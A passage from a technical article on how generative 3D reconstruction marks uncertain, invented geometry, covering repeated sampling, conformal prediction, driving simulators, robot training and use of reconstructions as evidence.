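The comparison comes from the paper that introduced QuantileGS, and even that method's correlations account for only 14 to 18% of the variation in error. The tests on LLFF and Mip-NeRF 360 withhold every eighth photograph, so the input photographs show most of what the test images contain. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well these maps would mark surfaces that no photograph shows.

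### Repeating the generation

A simpler test is to run a generator several times and see what changes. When Vuong and colleagues ran FixAnything five times, the quarter of pixels that varied least had a typical colour error of about 5% of the full brightness range (25.7 dB), compared with about 19% (14.4 dB) for the quarter that varied most. Buildings varied much more than sky and ground.

The method needs no training, and a gap this large makes it useful for finding doubtful pixels. Vuong and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. Some of the gap probably comes from plain surfaces, since the colour of a patch of sky is easy to guess. Because the test compares colours, a pale wall that moved 2 m between runs could count as stable.

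In the room with the cupboard, five samples at 60:40 odds all agree 9% of the time. When they do, they are right only 58% of the time, barely better than a single sample. Ten samples would all agree by chance less than 1% of the time, but ten runs of FixAnything at 50 denoising steps take about 50 minutes for one short clip.

Running the model more times cannot correct the odds it learned. Suppose its training rooms had flat walls 95% of the time. Five samples would then all show a flat wall in 77% of cases, and ten samples in 60%, whatever is behind the cupboard. In those cases, if there is an alcove, the user sees the same sharp, false wall every time. If only 60% of the rooms where people use the model have flat walls, 40% of these unanimous flat walls are wrong. Xu and colleagues make the same point about colour, where samples can agree closely and still share a bias.

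The test also doesn't work for some repair networks. Difix and SetDiff, a similar network for driving scenes, start from the faulty rendering and add no random noise, so a second run on the same rendering gives the same result.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns any estimate of uncertainty into a range with a stated success rate by checking it against data that the fitting did not use. Chu and colleagues apply it to whole images. For every pixel of a new view, their method gives a range of colours that should include the true one. They set aside $m$ photographs and calculate, for each, a score $R_v$: the smallest factor by which the program must scale the ranges so that they contain at least 90% of that photograph's pixels. They sort the scores and scale every range in new views by the $k$-th smallest, with

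$$k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the ranges are guaranteed to contain the true colour for at least 90% of the pixels in a new view. This guarantee requires that the rule for setting the ranges be fixed before anyone looks at the set-aside photographs, and that the photographs' scores be exchangeable with the new view's score, meaning that every ordering of the scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ ranks, so it falls within the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(m+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

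The 90% probability is an average over possible sets of set-aside photographs and new views, so it isn't guaranteed for any particular camera position. The guarantee still holds if the uncertainty map is poor, but the ranges are wider. Better estimates of which pixels and views are difficult made Chu and colleagues' ranges 22% narrower than constant-width ranges.

It also matters whether the program calibrates on pixels or on views. On 13 real scenes, calibrating on all pixels together covered 89.9% of pixels, but only 61.4% of views reached 90% coverage because the errors were concentrated in some views. Calibrating on views raised the share of views reaching 90% coverage to about 92%.

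QuantileGS uses conformal prediction to set an upper limit on the colour error of each pixel. It learns two numbers for each splat and uses them to render each pixel's predicted median error and the level that 90% of errors should stay below. It then adjusts the second prediction using set-aside photographs. Before this adjustment, the error stayed within the limit for 69.6% of test pixels on LLFF and 80.1% on Mip-NeRF 360. Afterwards, the shares were 89.6% and 92.1%. The conformal guarantee applies to pixels on average, not to each view or part of an image, and Xu and colleagues note that using separate photographs does not by itself establish the exchangeability that the guarantee requires.

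For invented surfaces, the main difficulty is meeting the guarantees' conditions. At $\alpha = 0.1$, Chu and colleagues' method needs at least nine set-aside photographs, because with eight, $k$ exceeds $m$ and the ranges become infinite. The room has only two photographs. Even with many photographs taken from in front of the cupboard, a view from behind it would not be exchangeable with them. A photograph of the hidden wall would solve this, but the wall has to be invented because there isn't one. Both guarantees also cover only colour, not the wall's depth.

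A program could calibrate across rooms instead. Suppose it always predicts a flat wall at 4 m, and someone has measured the hidden depth in 99 comparable rooms. For a 90% guarantee, the program sets the width of its range from the 90th smallest error in those rooms. If about 60% of the rooms have flat walls and 40% have alcoves 2 m deep, that error is 2 m, and the range of 4 m ± 2 m includes both possibilities. If 95% have flat walls, the error is a few centimetres, and the range misses every alcove. The guarantee still holds because alcoves make up only 5% of the rooms. In a terrace where 95% of the rooms have alcoves, the rooms are not exchangeable with the measured ones, and the same few-centimetre range is wrong 95% of the time.

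### Driving simulators

Developers of self-driving cars replay recorded drives in simulators and change what happens. If the simulated car leaves the recorded path, the simulator needs views that no camera recorded.

*LangDriveCTRL* (He, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2025) edits recorded drives from written instructions such as "insert a yellow taxi". It changes a splat model of the street, renders it, and passes the video through a diffusion model to make it look real. In one example, this last step removed the roof light from an inserted taxi. One diffusion pass improved FID from 43.5 to 36.8 but lowered the share of edits that matched the instruction from 88% to 65%, according to a vision-language model. The system therefore includes a program that reviews each result, tying the output more closely to the rendering if parts are missing and letting the diffusion model change more if the vehicle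 looks artificial. This brought the share back to 85% without worsening FID.

They also measured the effect on the road. A network finds the lane markings in each frame, and the score is how much these markings overlap with the real lanes, projected from a 3D map.

| Video | Lane overlap | 3D consistency |
|---|---|---|
| LangDriveCTRL, before diffusion | 52.11 | 74.07 |
| LangDriveCTRL, after diffusion | 50.96 | 72.64 |
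| ChatSim | 50.13 | 71.32 |
| Cosmos | 48.76 | 69.85 |

He and colleagues call the effect mild, and average lane overlap did fall by only 2%. But the average doesn't distinguish a slight blur in every scene, which would matter little to someone testing a car, from a severe failure in one, which would matter much more. If the score weights their 30 test scenes equally, a collapse in overlap from 52 to 17 in a single scene would produce the same drop.

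In *Enhancing Novel View Synthesis via Geometry Grounded Set Diffusion*, Zanjani, Cai and Habibian (2026) test views far from the recorded path. Their network, SetDiff, repairs several renderings together, using clean photographs and a map of each pixel's 3D position. In most tests, another vehicle pass or another camera supplied real photographs from the new positions. For nuScenes, they fitted the model to ten seconds of a drive and tested it on the next five. The table gives PSNR in decibels, then LPIPS.

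| Test | Splats, unrepaired | Difix3D | SetDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Para-Lane, one lane over | 17.05 / 0.446 | 17.62 / 0.234 | 20.20 / 0.208 |
| Para-Lane, two lanes over | 16.26 / 0.472 | 16.87 / 0.271 | 19.47 / 0.233 |
| EUVS, different route | 14.99 / 0.405 | 14.84 / 0.328 | 16.60 / 0.291 |
| nuScenes, up to 5 s ahead | 17.15 / 0.448 | 17.12 / 0.371 | 21.58 / 0.303 |

Difix3D improved LPIPS in the last two tests, but its PSNR fell slightly. SetDiff improved both scores in every test, so explicit geometry helps when the camera moves away from the recording. Its PSNR on a different route still corresponds to a typical colour error of 15%. The EUVS test also leaves out moving objects because they differ between passes, so it cannot reveal an invented pedestrian.

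Zanjani and colleagues report that when a new view overlaps little with the photographs, SetDiff relies more on its prior and can produce plausible but misaligned content. They consider this uncommon in driving, where new views usually still show much of what the cameras recorded. That is reasonable for a lane change, but less reassuring for a test of what a car does as it pulls out from behind a parked lorry, because the lorry hid the important part of the scene.

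All these scores measure images. A more direct test would be to run the same driving program on repaired video and on real footage of the same road, then count the decisions that differ.

### Robots trained in reconstructed scenes

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) reports a test of this more direct kind. The company reconstructs a workspace as a simulation, uses it to train a control policy (the program that chooses a robot's movements), and then runs the policy on real hardware. It reports that, with no real-world training data, policies plugged in cables, moved test tubes and picked pencils out of clutter for an hour without human help.

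To check the simulator, World Labs compared successive versions of several policies on one task, passing a cube between two robot arms. Each version had 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones, half with the cube in positions like those in training and half elsewhere. World Labs argues that a simulator does not have to match real success rates if it ranks policies in the same order as real trials do. The company says the order held across policies and training stages, and that failures occurred in similar places in simulation and reality.

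Ranking is the right test for choosing between policies, but the published text gives no figure for how closely the rankings agree, and 100 real trials are too few to distinguish similar policies. If two policies both succeed about 70% of the time, a difference of less than about 13 percentage points could easily be chance. With the 50 trials for each kind of cube position, that threshold rises to about 18 points.

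The test also provides little evidence about invented geometry, because World Labs recorded the robot, the objects and the surroundings before replaying the same movements in simulation and reality to check whether they matched. In September 2026, World Labs presented Atlas, which generates whatever its photographs leave out, as a tool for the same kind of robot work. If Atlas put a flat wall behind the cupboard where the real room has an alcove, two policies that differ only in how they handle alcoves would score the same in the simulator, but one of them might get stuck in the real room.

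A reconstructed room with invented geometry can still be useful for training robots. A robot that practises in many versions of a room, some with an alcove and some without, is better prepared than one that has only seen a flat wall. World Labs already varies lighting, clutter and object positions in this way. Invented geometry does more harm when someone uses a single version to plan a route through a particular room.

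### Evidence, archives and surveys

Vuong and colleagues argue that generative repair is useful because it fills unobserved regions plausibly, and they count invented geometry as a failure only when it contradicts the photographs. Paul and colleagues warn that hallucinated geometry "may be mistaken for evidence" in forensic and medical reconstruction and in autonomous driving. They recommend geometric checks, calibrated uncertainty or human review. They base their warning on the SysCON3D tests, which did not measure errors in forensic cases.

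The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A film-maker can use the invented wall behind the cupboard whether or not it is right, but an investigator asking whether someone could have hidden there cannot. Vuong and colleagues' definition does not count the wall as a failure, because it contradicts nothing in the photographs. That definition is therefore too narrow for reconstructions used as evidence. They suggest that future systems reconstruct what the photographs show and use a generator only for the rest. This would help, because a program that keeps the two kinds of geometry separate can also label them.

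Some archives avoid the problem by leaving gaps. Huxiu's *李飞飞的World Labs新发布的世界模型，是真的世界模型吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, contrasts Atlas with Funes World, a project that photographs buildings around the world, including ones about to be altered. Its public archive has more than 2,100 models from at least 19 countries. According to the article, the project would rather leave a part missing than have a generative model fill it in. This makes sense for a building that may soon be gone, because a gap stays recognisable but nobody will be able to check a guess later.

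Surveyors face a related problem when they take measurements from the model. Huxiu points out that depth maps, point clouds and splats from Atlas let a user measure the distance from a table to a wall. The software returns a number whether the wall came from a photograph or a generator. In the room with the cupboard, a floor plan drawn from the false flat wall would omit a 3 m² alcove. A measuring tool could prevent this by checking the exposure at both ends of each measurement and giving no distance when either is zero. This works only if the exposure values survive export, for example from splats to a mesh.
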